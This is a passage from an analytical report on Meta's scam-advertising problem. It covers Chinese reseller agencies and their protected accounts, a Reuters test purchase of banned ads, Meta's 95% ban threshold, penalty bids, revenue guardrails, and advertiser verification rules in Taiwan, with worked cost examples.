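Platforms treat an account's history and the agency behind it as evidence about the person using it, but that evidence is useless if the account holder rents the account to strangers. According to Reuters's description of internal documents, Meta's Chinese agency system made such rentals easy and protected the resulting ads.

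China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, its "top-tier resellers", and pays them a commission of about 10%. These agencies can share their accounts with smaller, second-tier agencies, which find the advertisers. Meta may therefore know who the large agency is but not the smaller agency or the advertiser.

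Ads from the large agencies' accounts also get special treatment, known inside Meta as "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". Automated systems often shut down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as they flag it, but a flagged ad from a protected account stays live until a person has looked at it, which may take days or never happen. Meta staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to gain "massive impressions". One official partner, Yinolink, promised clients on its website an "80% lower chance of suspension".

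Protecting large partners from mistaken takedowns is reasonable if nearly all their ads are honest, because most flags will then be false alarms. Meta's figures suggest that this was not true in China. The company had more than $18 billion in advertising revenue from China in 2024, and calculated that about 19% of it, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The documents do not give a separate figure for fake endorsements.

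Meta then set up a team to deal with the problem, and banned ads fell to 9% of its Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024. Late that year the company asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on admitting new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

| Period | Banned ads as a share of Meta's China ad revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024, before the crackdown | 19% |
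| End of 2024 | 9% |
| Mid-2025 | About 16% |

Reuters linked the pause to an intervention by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but could not establish what he had said. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the special team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

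Even on Meta's account, the company could halve the share of banned ads within months, but the figures are less clear about why the share rose again. Reuters pointed to a new group of agencies. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, puts the number of agencies that Meta let back in at 4,000, and about half of the $240 million a year they brought in came from ads that broke Meta's rules. But Stone said that Meta had frozen new admissions again in late 2024 because of this misconduct. Either the agencies already admitted caused most of the rise, or ending the special team's other work contributed more.

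If Chinese revenue in 2025 was similar to the year before, a rise from 9% to 16% would be worth about $1.3 billion a year, roughly ten times the $120 million from those agencies' banned ads. The established partners were probably a larger part of the problem. In May 2025 Meta staff looked at 800 Chinese accounts that had generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month, and found that more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts that represented $2.8 million of the $28 million. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

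Propellerfish blamed Meta's "own behaviour and policies" for encouraging corruption in this market. Its consultants posed as customers to approach sellers, and one specialist in getting ads past enforcement told them that breaking the rules made little difference to him. They found TikTok stricter, and said that Google required thorough identity checks. This is evidence of what fraudsters believe, which can affect where they advertise, but it doesn't measure how many scams each platform stops.

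Since early 2025, Meta's main countermeasure has been to pay agencies less if they bring in too many violating ads, and it says it has cut ties with some. It also says that it blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them, and that it detected more than 99% of the violating reseller accounts itself. That percentage leaves out any violating accounts that Meta missed. Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Facebook, suggested to Lazarus that Meta should measure each partner's violation rate and drop those with the highest rates.

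### The Reuters test

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tried to buy banned ads through this system. He set up a flimsy website and Facebook pages for "Jeff Horwitz Research" and wrote an ad that asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He approached three agencies: Bluefocus in Vietnam, Green Orange in Hong Kong and Uproas in Estonia. He used his real name and told them that he did not intend to follow Meta's rules.

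All three agreed to do business with him. Each charged $30 or less to set up an account, plus a share of his spending, and wanted payment in cryptocurrency. Two of the accounts came from GatherOne and Cheetah Mobile, which are among Meta's top Chinese partners. The third carried the name of a company that Meta said was not an official partner. A Bluefocus representative later told Reuters that the agency doesn't run banned ads.

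Horwitz planned to spend about $300 and aimed the ads at the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil. Meta's software offered him AI-written variants with bolder promises, which he declined. The ads began to go live within 20 minutes. They ran for a week, reached more than 20,000 users and drew more than three dozen inquiries. Horwitz told those who inquired that he was a reporter. If he spent the whole $300, he paid less than 1.5 cents per person reached.

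The test was small and used no celebrity. It was also an easy case for review, because Horwitz did not cloak his website or hide his name, and the ad itself contained the promise that broke the rules. The result doesn't show whether Meta's classifiers missed the ads, or flagged them but left them up because of the agencies' protection. In an early trial without an agency, Meta's systems shut down flagged ads immediately, which suggests that the protection kept the later ads up, but one trial is weak evidence.

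Horwitz had found Bluefocus and Green Orange in Meta's public directory of approved partners. After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted the directory and said it was reviewing the programme.

### Meta's lawsuits

On 26 February 2026 Meta announced lawsuits against four advertising operations, three of them over celeb-bait. One is the Brazilian healthcare case over altered celebrity voices, which is against two individuals. A second Brazilian case is against a group called Brites, which allegedly advertised health products with deepfakes of a prominent physician and sold courses teaching others to do the same. In China, Meta sued Shenzhen Yunzheng Technology, which it accuses of using famous faces to draw people in the United States, Japan and elsewhere into fake investment groups.

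In the fourth case, Meta alleges that Lý Văn Lâm, in Vietnam, used cloaking to hide ads that offered heavily discounted goods from brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey. People who gave their card details never received the goods, and recurring charges appeared on their cards.

No ruling appears to have been published in any of the four cases by early December 2026. *Meta Targets Chinese Co. For 'Celeb-Bait' Ad Fraud Scheme* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Meta filed the Chinese case in a federal court in California. Law360's docket page for the Vietnamese case, *Meta Platforms Inc. v. Lam* (2026), classifies it as a contract dispute, which suggests that Meta is relying at least partly on the terms that advertisers accept. Even if Meta wins, it may struggle to collect damages from defendants in Vietnam or China. The suits could still help if they expose the people behind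 the accounts. However, Meta has filed more than 60 lawsuits against people who abuse its platforms, and the scams have continued.

Drauzio Varella, an oncologist whom Brites impersonated, called the legal action "a drop in the ocean" and accused Meta's platforms of being partners in the fraud because they earn money by spreading it, according to Arab News.

Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners that had rented out trusted accounts or sold fake services for lifting bans, and promised to vet its partners better. GatherOne, whose account Horwitz had used, kept its partner status and in January 2026 received four awards at a Meta event for agencies in Hong Kong. In July, Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* linked GatherOne to more than 7,600 ads for nudifying apps in the EU, where the law requires platforms to disclose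 who paid for an ad. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) found GatherOne still listed as one of Meta's 11 official agents in China. GatherOne said it complied with Meta's policies and had stopped opening new ad accounts for nudifying and face-swapping services.

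## How certain a platform must be before it bans an advertiser

Hiding often works only partly. The review software may miss the Duarte trading app but detect that a rented account has suddenly changed its audience, or that users have complained about similar ads. The platform then suspects the advertiser without proof, and must choose a certainty threshold, the estimated probability of fraud above which it bans an advertiser. Meta's threshold is 95%, according to the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted.

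### Where a threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that the man behind the Duarte ad is a fraudster, so the probability that he is honest is 1 − p. Banning him does harm only if he is honest, and leaving him alone does harm only if he is a fraudster. Let W be the harm of a wrongful ban and M the harm of missing a fraudster.

expected cost of a ban = (1 − p) × W

expected cost of no ban = p × M

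A ban is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

p > W ÷ (W + M)

The right threshold for a ban depends only on how harmful a wrongful ban is relative to missing a fraudster. If the two are equally harmful, the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not a fraudster. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a wrongful ban is four times as harmful as a miss, and 95% makes sense if it is 19 times as harmful, because 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95.

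The formula assumes that the software's estimates are accurate, so that about 95 of every 100 advertisers it rates 95% likely to be fraudsters are fraudsters. Meta doesn't appear to have published a check of whether this is true. If only 80 were, the rule would in practice be an 80% threshold, and 20 of every 100 advertisers banned at that rating would be honest, instead of 5.

### Whose costs count

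Suppose a wrongful ban costs an honest online shop €5,000 in lost profit while it appeals, and a missed fraudster takes €50,000 from victims before the platform catches them. The threshold for a ban is then a 5,000 ÷ 55,000, or about 9%, probability that the advertiser is a fraudster. If victims' losses stayed the same, a wrongful ban would have to cost €950,000 to justify a 95% threshold.

The result changes if the platform counts only its own money. Suppose an honest shop would have brought it €1,900 in future profit, while a fraudster costs it €100 in complaints and expected fines, after subtracting what he pays for ads. The platform should then ban only if it is at least 95% certain. If his ad payments exceed the complaints and fines, the net cost M is negative and no level of certainty justifies a ban under the formula.

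Meta's documents show that it compared fines with revenue, but not how it arrived at 95%. According to one document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. Another, from November 2024, said Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", a group that includes ads falsely claiming to represent a public figure. The same document said the company's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

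Regulation could change the calculation without setting a threshold. Meta estimated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Under such rules, Meta would bear part of the victims' €50,000 loss, so a lower threshold for banning advertisers would suit it better.

Duarte also loses something if supporters blame her for their losses. In 2022, according to Reuters, Meta told staff to focus mainly on scams that impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these might upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce revenue. So Meta did count the harm to famous people, at least where it could also harm Meta. A doctor known only in one region is less able to harm Meta in this way. The focus on brands didn't last, since by early 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about brand rights.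 Stone said the company had since substantially expanded its staff working on scam ads.

### How many strikes

Meta also counted how often it had flagged an advertiser. According to a 2024 document, it would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some big spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. EMARKETER's *Instagram and Facebook face ‘epidemic of scams,’ becoming a base for fraud* cites a Wall Street Journal report that gave a range of 8 to 32 strikes before a ban, or 4 to 16 if an employee escalated the case. Because 500 is far above that range, the documents may describe different periods or kinds of strike.

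Eight flags can be consistent with a 95% threshold, but only if each flag is weak evidence. Suppose an advertiser has a 10% chance of being a fraudster before any flags, and a fraudster is twice as likely as an honest advertiser to receive each flag. If the flags are independent, seven of them raise the probability to about 93% and eight to about 97%. If a fraudster is three times as likely to receive each flag, five flags are enough to pass 95%.

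A count of 500 strikes means little without knowing how many ads the advertiser ran, even if it sounds indefensible by comparison. An honest retailer with 100,000 ads would collect 500 strikes if the software wrongly flagged one ad in 200. A fair rule for large accounts would use the share of ads flagged. In 2024, for example, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta kept the company as a customer and charged it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties, but did not say when.

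Meta didn't always remove advertisers that its own staff had singled out. In 2025 an employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still live more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them.

### Penalty bids

Beijing Tengze's surcharge was a penalty bid, a higher price that Meta charges in the ad auction to advertisers it suspects of fraud but has not banned. Meta introduced penalty bids in 2024, and documents from that summer called them a centrepiece of its work against scams.

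Reuters did not report the formula or the size of the surcharge. A simple version would divide the suspect's auction score by a penalty factor:

score = bid × estimated chance of a response ÷ penalty factor

In the auction described earlier, the Duarte fraudster bid €5 a click with a 4% chance of a click, and an honest broker bid €8 with a 1% chance. Suppose a click is worth at most €5 to the fraudster, because one click in 400 leads to a €2,000 deposit. Suppose also that a third advertiser has a score of 0.05, and that the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, as in many online auctions.

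| Platform's action | Fraudster's score | Winner | Price per click | Platform's income per 100 displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.20 | Fraudster | €2.00 | €8.00 |
| Penalty factor of 2 | 0.10 | Fraudster | €4.00 | €16.00 |
| Penalty factor of 3 | 0.067 | Broker | €6.67 | €6.67 |
| Ban | None | Broker | €5.00 | €5.00 |

With a penalty factor of 2, the fraudster pays twice as much, still makes €1 on each click, and reaches the same viewers, while the platform's income doubles. He drops out only when the factor exceeds 2.5. The platform's income is highest just before that point. Once he drops out, the platform earns less than it did without a penalty.

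The penalty factor needed to remove the fraudster depends on how much he takes from each victim. If the average deposit is €8,000 instead of €2,000, a click is worth €20 to him, and the factor must be above 10. Penalties are therefore weakest against the scams that take the most from each victim. They can also drive out advertisers with thin margins, whether or not they are honest. If the software wrongly suspects the broker and applies a factor of 2, his score falls from 0.08 to 0.04 and he loses to the third advertiser, although the fraudster would survive the same penalty.

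In a real auction, the fraudster meets different rivals each time, so a penalty would probably make him lose some displays instead of all or none. This fits Meta's account. Stone said that the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the extra money from the remaining scammers did not make up for the revenue Meta lost on ads it stopped selling.

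The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, sued Meta in 2026 over scam ads. Its complaint, quoted in KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*, alleges that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". In the example, this is true with a factor of 2 but not 3. Meta's test results suggest that it was false on average, although it could still have been true of some advertisers, including very profitable ones.

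The tests compared penalties with doing nothing, and critics want a comparison with bans. In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, asked Meta to provide evidence by 4 March that higher prices deter fraud better than more proactive methods. No reply appears to have been published. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* also questions Meta's use of a fall in scam reports as evidence, because Meta fails to act on tens of thousands of valid reports. Users who expect Meta to ignore them may stop reporting.

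This policy also raises prices for honest advertisers. In the table, the broker wins against a penalised fraudster but pays €6.67 a click, compared with €5.00 if the platform had banned the fraudster. County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), the Californian county's lawsuit against Meta, filed in May, makes the same point about prices. Search Engine Journal, a marketing trade site, warned advertisers that they may be competing against suspected scam ads without knowing it.

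The county also relies on the "quality" value that Meta adds to each bid. In its example, a $2 bid with a quality value of $2 beats a $3 bid with a quality value of $0.50. The county argues that Meta must either give scam ads no quality value, which would show that it recognises them, or reward them with a positive one. This is unconvincing because the value reflects things such as an ad's relevance to its audience. A fraudulent ad could get a high value because it shows Duarte's face, even if no one at Meta had judged it honest, and a dull but honest ad could get zero. Penalty bids are much better evidence of what Meta knew, since Meta charges them only when it suspects fraud.

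### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to an internal document from February of that year. The limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

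Both descriptions could be accurate, because a projection can work as a budget if a manager tells staff to stay within it. If the team did treat it as a limit, it would have been a second threshold, because once the team had used up the allowance, it could not have acted against even an advertiser it was almost certain was a fraudster.

How tight the limit was depends on how Meta counted losses, which Reuters did not report. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together been bringing in $67 million a month. If Meta counted all of that as lost, two months without those campaigns would have used up nearly the whole $135 million allowance. But when a platform bans an advertiser, it sells the space to someone else. In the Duarte example, a ban reduces the platform's income from €8 to €5 per 100 displays, so it loses only three-eighths of what the fraudster was paying. At that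 rate, the allowance would cover bans on advertisers who spent about $360 million.

### Meta's estimates and targets

Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, or about $16 billion. A narrower estimate put annual revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion. Neither figure separates out fake celebrity endorsements.

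Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give it. In March 2026 David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work against organised threats, repeated the criticism and again gave no figure, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. He said the estimate included ads that "didn't actually violate our scam policies". That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate was also meant to cover illegal gambling and banned goods, and because Meta had found that most of the scams reported by Singapore's police did not break its policies.

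After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives set targets for cutting the share of revenue that came from banned ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. County of Santa Clara objects that Meta could meet such targets just by earning more from other ads. Revenue growth does weaken the targets. Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025, so a full year at 7.3% would still mean $14.7 billion from banned ads, only 12% less than in 2024. If revenue grew by another 20% in 2026, the 6% target would allow $14.5 billion, almost as much.

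### Is 95% too high?

The best argument for a high threshold is the harm that mistaken bans do to small businesses. A shop that finds most of its customers through Instagram can lose much of its income overnight, and it may have to appeal to the company whose software made the mistake. Suppose 10,000 advertisers have estimated fraud probabilities between 50% and 95%, averaging 70%. If those estimates are accurate, banning them all would remove about 7,000 fraudsters and 3,000 honest businesses.

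Bans also hurt honest advertisers more than criminals. A shop loses its page, followers and advertising history, whereas a fraudster can cheaply open or rent another account. If the fraudster who would have taken €50,000 over a month is back the next day, the ban prevents only about €1,700 of losses, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 9% to 75%. That is still below 95%, but a platform that can't keep banned advertisers out has less reason to ban them on suspicion. Checking advertisers' identities would make bans more effective and so justify a lower threshold, although Meta put the cost of checking everyone at about $2 billion.

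The best argument against the 95% rule is that a platform can hold a suspect's ads while it checks who he is and whether Duarte agreed to appear, rather than either banning him or selling him space. If a short hold costs an honest shop €250 and the check reliably catches fraudsters, a hold is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above about 13%, even if it prevents only one day of losses. In the example with 10,000 suspects, the 3,000 honest businesses would face a delay but keep their accounts. Meta instead chose to keep running ads from people it considered likely scammers and to charge them more.

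PYMNTS, a payments news site, objects instead that 95% is far above the standard of proof most regulators need in consumer protection cases. The comparison is only partly fair. American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, but they hear the defendant first, whereas Meta's software bans advertisers without a hearing. But a company needs much less proof than a court to decline an ad, because declining one doesn't punish anyone. Google suspends impersonators without warning and still reports that its wrongful suspensions have fallen, so strict enforcement need not mean more mistakes.

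### What changed in 2026

Meta does not appear to have announced any change to the 95% rule, its strike limits or penalty bids in 2026, though it did announce more automated enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes models that the company continuously checks for accuracy, but it does not mention a threshold for banning advertisers. Better software could increase bans even under the same rule. If new evidence raised the scores of 5,000 of the example's 7,000 fraudsters above 95%, Meta could ban them without banning many more honest advertisers.

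Meta may also have changed the threshold without announcing it. The County of Santa Clara alleges that Meta can raise the threshold, and so show more illicit ads, to smooth its earnings or meet revenue targets. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has not yet proved it, and cites no specific document. Its lawsuit, or the one Rhode Island brought in October, could force Meta to disclose any changes to the threshold. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports the state's case.

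Meta's clearest public commitment for 2026 is its goal of getting 90% of its ad revenue from advertisers with verified identities by the end of the year, up from 70% in March.

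## Verifying who the advertiser is

Advertiser verification checks the identity of the person or company that pays for an ad. It does not establish whether the ad is true or whether Ana Duarte agreed to appear in it. It is most useful after a complaint or a ban, because a platform that knows an advertiser's legal name can refuse that advertiser's later attempts to return, and the police or Duarte's lawyers have someone to look for.

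### What platforms ask for and what users see

Facebook began checking political advertisers in 2018, after Russian advertisers had posed as American activists during the 2016 election. According to the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, political advertisers had to supply a valid identity document and confirm a US address, and users could see each advertiser's name and location.

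Taiwan's current rules go further by requiring platforms to verify both the publisher of an ad and whoever funds it, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners. Platforms choose a method that suits the risk, such as a digital signature, a one-time password or a comparison with bank account details. A one-time password is weaker evidence of identity than a bank account match because it typically shows only that someone controls a phone number, while a bank has usually already checked its customer's identity.

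The ad must then name the publisher and the funder, or link to their names if space is short. One name is enough if the platform has verified both and considers them low-risk. Google opened a public database of advertisers in 2023, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Such a database would help Duarte's agent more than it would help a viewer, who would have to doubt the video before looking up who paid for it, and might find only an unfamiliar company name.

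### Getting past the check

The Duarte fraudster could respond to an identity check by forging documents. Propellerfish, the consultancy that studied Meta's Chinese advertising business, found that advertisers there used AI tools to produce fake documents in case Meta asked for them. Checking documents against a government register would catch an invented person, but not necessarily a stolen identity.

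He could also register a shell company, whose papers would be genuine. Beijing Tengze, the large advertiser that Meta charged more instead of banning, gave a headquarters address that did not exist. Reuters looked for it and ended up on a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing. Its majority owner controls another company, Shenzhen Fugaoda, which Chinese records list as active but whose official address was an empty office. Shenzhen Fugaoda would have passed a check of its registration alone. It is unclear whether Meta had verified either company.

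In the original example, the advertiser rents an agency's account, so the platform would verify the agency instead of him. Taiwan's requirement to identify the funder addresses this gap, but the platform still relies on the agency to say truthfully who is paying.

Verification alone would probably not have stopped the Duarte ad, but it could make a ban last longer. If the fraudster needed ten days instead of one to obtain a new identity, a ban would save his victims about €16,700, and the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 75% to 23%. A verified name would also be something reliable to compare with Duarte's list of sponsors in a register of consents.

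### Google checks nearly everyone and Meta checks by risk

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. It also limits how widely new accounts can advertise. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* credits verification with "helping keep bad actors out", but according to the same report, Google suspended more than 4 million accounts for scam-related activity that year. The report does not give the number that had passed verification. Meta staff who reviewed online forums for fraudsters in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, but their document did not explain why.

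According to Meta (2026), whether an advertiser must verify its identity depends on where its ads run, whether it has broken the rules before, and whether its type of ad is prone to abuse. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024, and Meta wants to raise their share from 70% to 90% this year.

These percentages are not comparable with Google's, because Google counts advertisers and Meta counts revenue. A few big brands bring in a lot of money, so Meta could reach a high share of revenue while leaving most of its advertisers unchecked. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports a figure that is easier to compare with Google's. In November 2026, Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said that 50% of "our advertisers" were verified. If she meant advertisers worldwide, Meta is far behind where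 Google was in 2025, but she may have meant only those in her region.

The two companies may also mean different things by "verified". Some of Meta's verified advertisers bought a badge that comes with an identity check. In November 2024, Meta staff saw an advantage in adopting verification voluntarily, because the company could "set our own definitions of verification".

The Record asked Meta why its goal was not 100%, and Meta replied that verification works best as part of a "risk-based approach". Meta says the unverified 10% will come from low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop". But 10% of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion that Meta projected from all ads for scams and banned goods in 2024. Meta could therefore meet its target even if unverified advertisers placed every such ad, so the target's effect depends on how well Meta can tell a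 low-risk business from a fraudster. The Duarte fraudster shows the review system a football news site, which makes him look more like a low-risk business than a broker. Such cloaking can defeat a rule that requires documents only from advertisers who look risky, but he would still have to provide them under a universal rule.

Meta's data suggest that unverified advertisers cause more harm. A 2022 analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, though that last category could include many legal products. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. In Taiwan, Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If the analysis compared total amounts, a third of the problematic advertising still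 came from advertisers who had submitted their details.

### What universal verification would cost

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who stayed unverified could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate probably includes much more than a vendor's fee. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process was too slow, regardless of the price.

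The lost revenue is the larger cost, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which advertisers would leave. The 4.8% could come mostly from fraudsters, whose money Meta says it doesn't want, or mostly from small shops that never finished the forms, in which case universal verification would do real damage to honest businesses. Managers also worried that if Meta verified every advertiser, fewer companies might pay for "Verified for Business", a subscription costing up to $349.99 a month that includes a badge and better customer support.

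According to Meta's documents, the company could introduce universal advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks. Its internal "playbook" instead advised staff to offer regulators a voluntary scheme a year before an expected law, ask for time to let it work, and after six months verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If a law passed anyway, staff were to ask for an extension. In Hong Kong, a Meta lobbyist wrote that financial regulators had relaxed rules that would have required financial advertisers to be verified. The regulators told Reuters that they had no power to impose such a requirement themselves.

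Meta's staff planned to announce in early 2025 that the company would voluntarily verify all advertisers, but Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools".

### What happened in Taiwan

Taiwan is the best available test of that claim because it required verification when most countries had not. In 2023, after a sharp rise in investment scam ads, it ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta got the extra time it asked for, but its progress did not satisfy regulators.

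A broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, took effect in summer 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, another law firm's summary, says that the government named four foreign platforms that September: Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging service LINE. From 1 January 2025 they had to verify and disclose the identities of all advertisers and funders, not just financial ones. The wider requirement matters for the Duarte ad because a platform that saw only the football site might not recognise the ad as financial. The law also requires platforms to remove a suspected scam ad within 24 hours of an official notice.

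Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the total fines would exceed Meta's profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than not complying. Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline.

The fines that followed were much smaller. Taipei Times (2025), TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025) and TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported them as they were issued.

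| 2025 | Fine on Meta | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May | NT$1 million | Two ads that did not disclose the advertiser and funder |
| July | NT$15 million | 23 cases of incomplete information about advertisers |
| August | NT$2.5 million | Failure to remove false ads within 24 hours |

The fines total about $590,000. Meta estimated that, before the law, about $342 million a year of its advertising in Taiwan broke its rules, so the fines equalled roughly 15 hours of that income. When Digital Watch published *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties*, in the law's early months, police had referred 15 cases and two had led to fines.

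The August fine followed complaints from Taipei's city government about 1,763 ads, of which 1,686 lacked proper disclosure. Many ads were therefore still running without the required names half a year after the duty began, though missing labels don't prove that Meta had skipped the identity checks. At the ministry's May rate of NT$500,000 per ad, the fines for those 1,686 ads would have come to NT$843 million, or about $28 million. The threat of such sums seems to have changed Meta's behaviour more than the fines it paid did.

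### Falls of 96% and 29%

At the end of 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter rules over the past year had cut investment scam ads by 96% and identity-impersonation scam ads by 94%. These categories are the closest to fake celebrity endorsements. In Meta's own tests, compulsory verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%.

Both sets of figures could be right. Meta measured an immediate change in scam ads in general, while the ministry measured the change in two types over a year. The ministry's figures also reflect Taiwan's other measures, such as scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system, opening a portal where citizens report fraud, and enforcing the 24-hour removal rule. If verification removed 29% of investment scam ads, the other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the rest to produce a total fall of 96%. That is possible but would be a very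 large reduction, so verification may have worked better on investment scams than on other scams.

Reuters did not report how the ministry counted the ads. If the ministry relied on its scanner and on citizens' reports, the number could also have fallen because fraudsters learned to avoid the scanner and some ads were missed. Meta's figure of "up to" 29% is the best result, and the typical one may have been lower.

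Scam ads were still a problem in Taiwan in 2026. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, published by the ministry in September, includes TikTok's report that it removed 45,063 scam ads in the six months to March after the authorities reported them. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, an average of about 380,000 a month. These totals can't confirm or refute a 96% fall, because they include ads that users never saw and don't show the trend. But the ministry's priorities for 2026 include stronger blacklists and better detection of related accounts to stop banned advertisers from returning, which suggests that verification has not solved that problem.

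### Where the blocked ads went

An advertiser can target several countries with one campaign, and Meta's system divides the budget among them. When Taiwan blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta showed the ads more often in the campaign's other countries. According to a Meta document from March 2025, revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and this "would go for harm as well".

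Suppose the Duarte fraudster spends €900 a day across Spain, Portugal and Italy and pays €2 a click, which brings him 150 clicks in each country. Spain then requires verification, and he refuses. If the price stays the same, the €900 buys 225 clicks each in Portugal and Italy. His clicks in Spain fall by 100%, but he reaches as many victims in total as before and the platform earns as much. The extra clicks would probably cost more, because the system would have to show the ad to less interested people. If the price rose to €2.25, he would get 400 clicks instead of 450, a fall of 11%.

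According to the documents that Reuters described, Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, but they do not include the share of blocked ads that moved in this way. The same thing happened on a small scale in Reuters's own test of Meta's review. When Jeff Horwitz bought his get-rich-quick ads, Meta's system would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification, so he spent his money on viewers elsewhere.

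A scam ad featuring a doctor known in only one region would persuade few people abroad, whereas fans in many countries would recognise Duarte. But a fraudster with a video generator can replace the doctor with someone famous in the next country, so the need for a locally known face probably makes scams slower to move abroad but doesn't stop them.

Because verification in one country can push scam ads into others, a national government can protect its own residents while reducing scams worldwide by much less than its statistics suggest. This displacement also gives other governments a reason to require verification. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in the newly affected countries were likely to crack down too, although Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes. Meta's staff concluded that verification would relocate scams unless it was "enforced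 globally".

A platform could reduce displacement without waiting for every government to require verification. If an advertiser drops Taiwan from a campaign when asked for identification, the platform has reason to ask for it again before showing the ads in Spain. Some honest advertisers will drop Taiwan just to avoid the paperwork, so the platform should ask for documents rather than ban them. Meta already has this information, and using it would cost far less than checking every advertiser.

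Governments have continued to act separately. Australia requires verification of financial advertisers and can fine Meta up to A$50 million if it fails to detect scams, while Britain imposes no financial penalty for running scam ads, according to Reuters. Singapore said at the end of 2025 that it would broaden its verification rules. The largest change could come from the European Commission, which in December 2026 named advertiser verification as one way for Meta to address the Commission's preliminary findings. A requirement covering all 27 EU countries would stop fraudsters from avoiding verification by moving their ads from Spain to Portugal, for example, though they could still advertise in Britain or Brazil.

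## What the enforcement records show about failure rates

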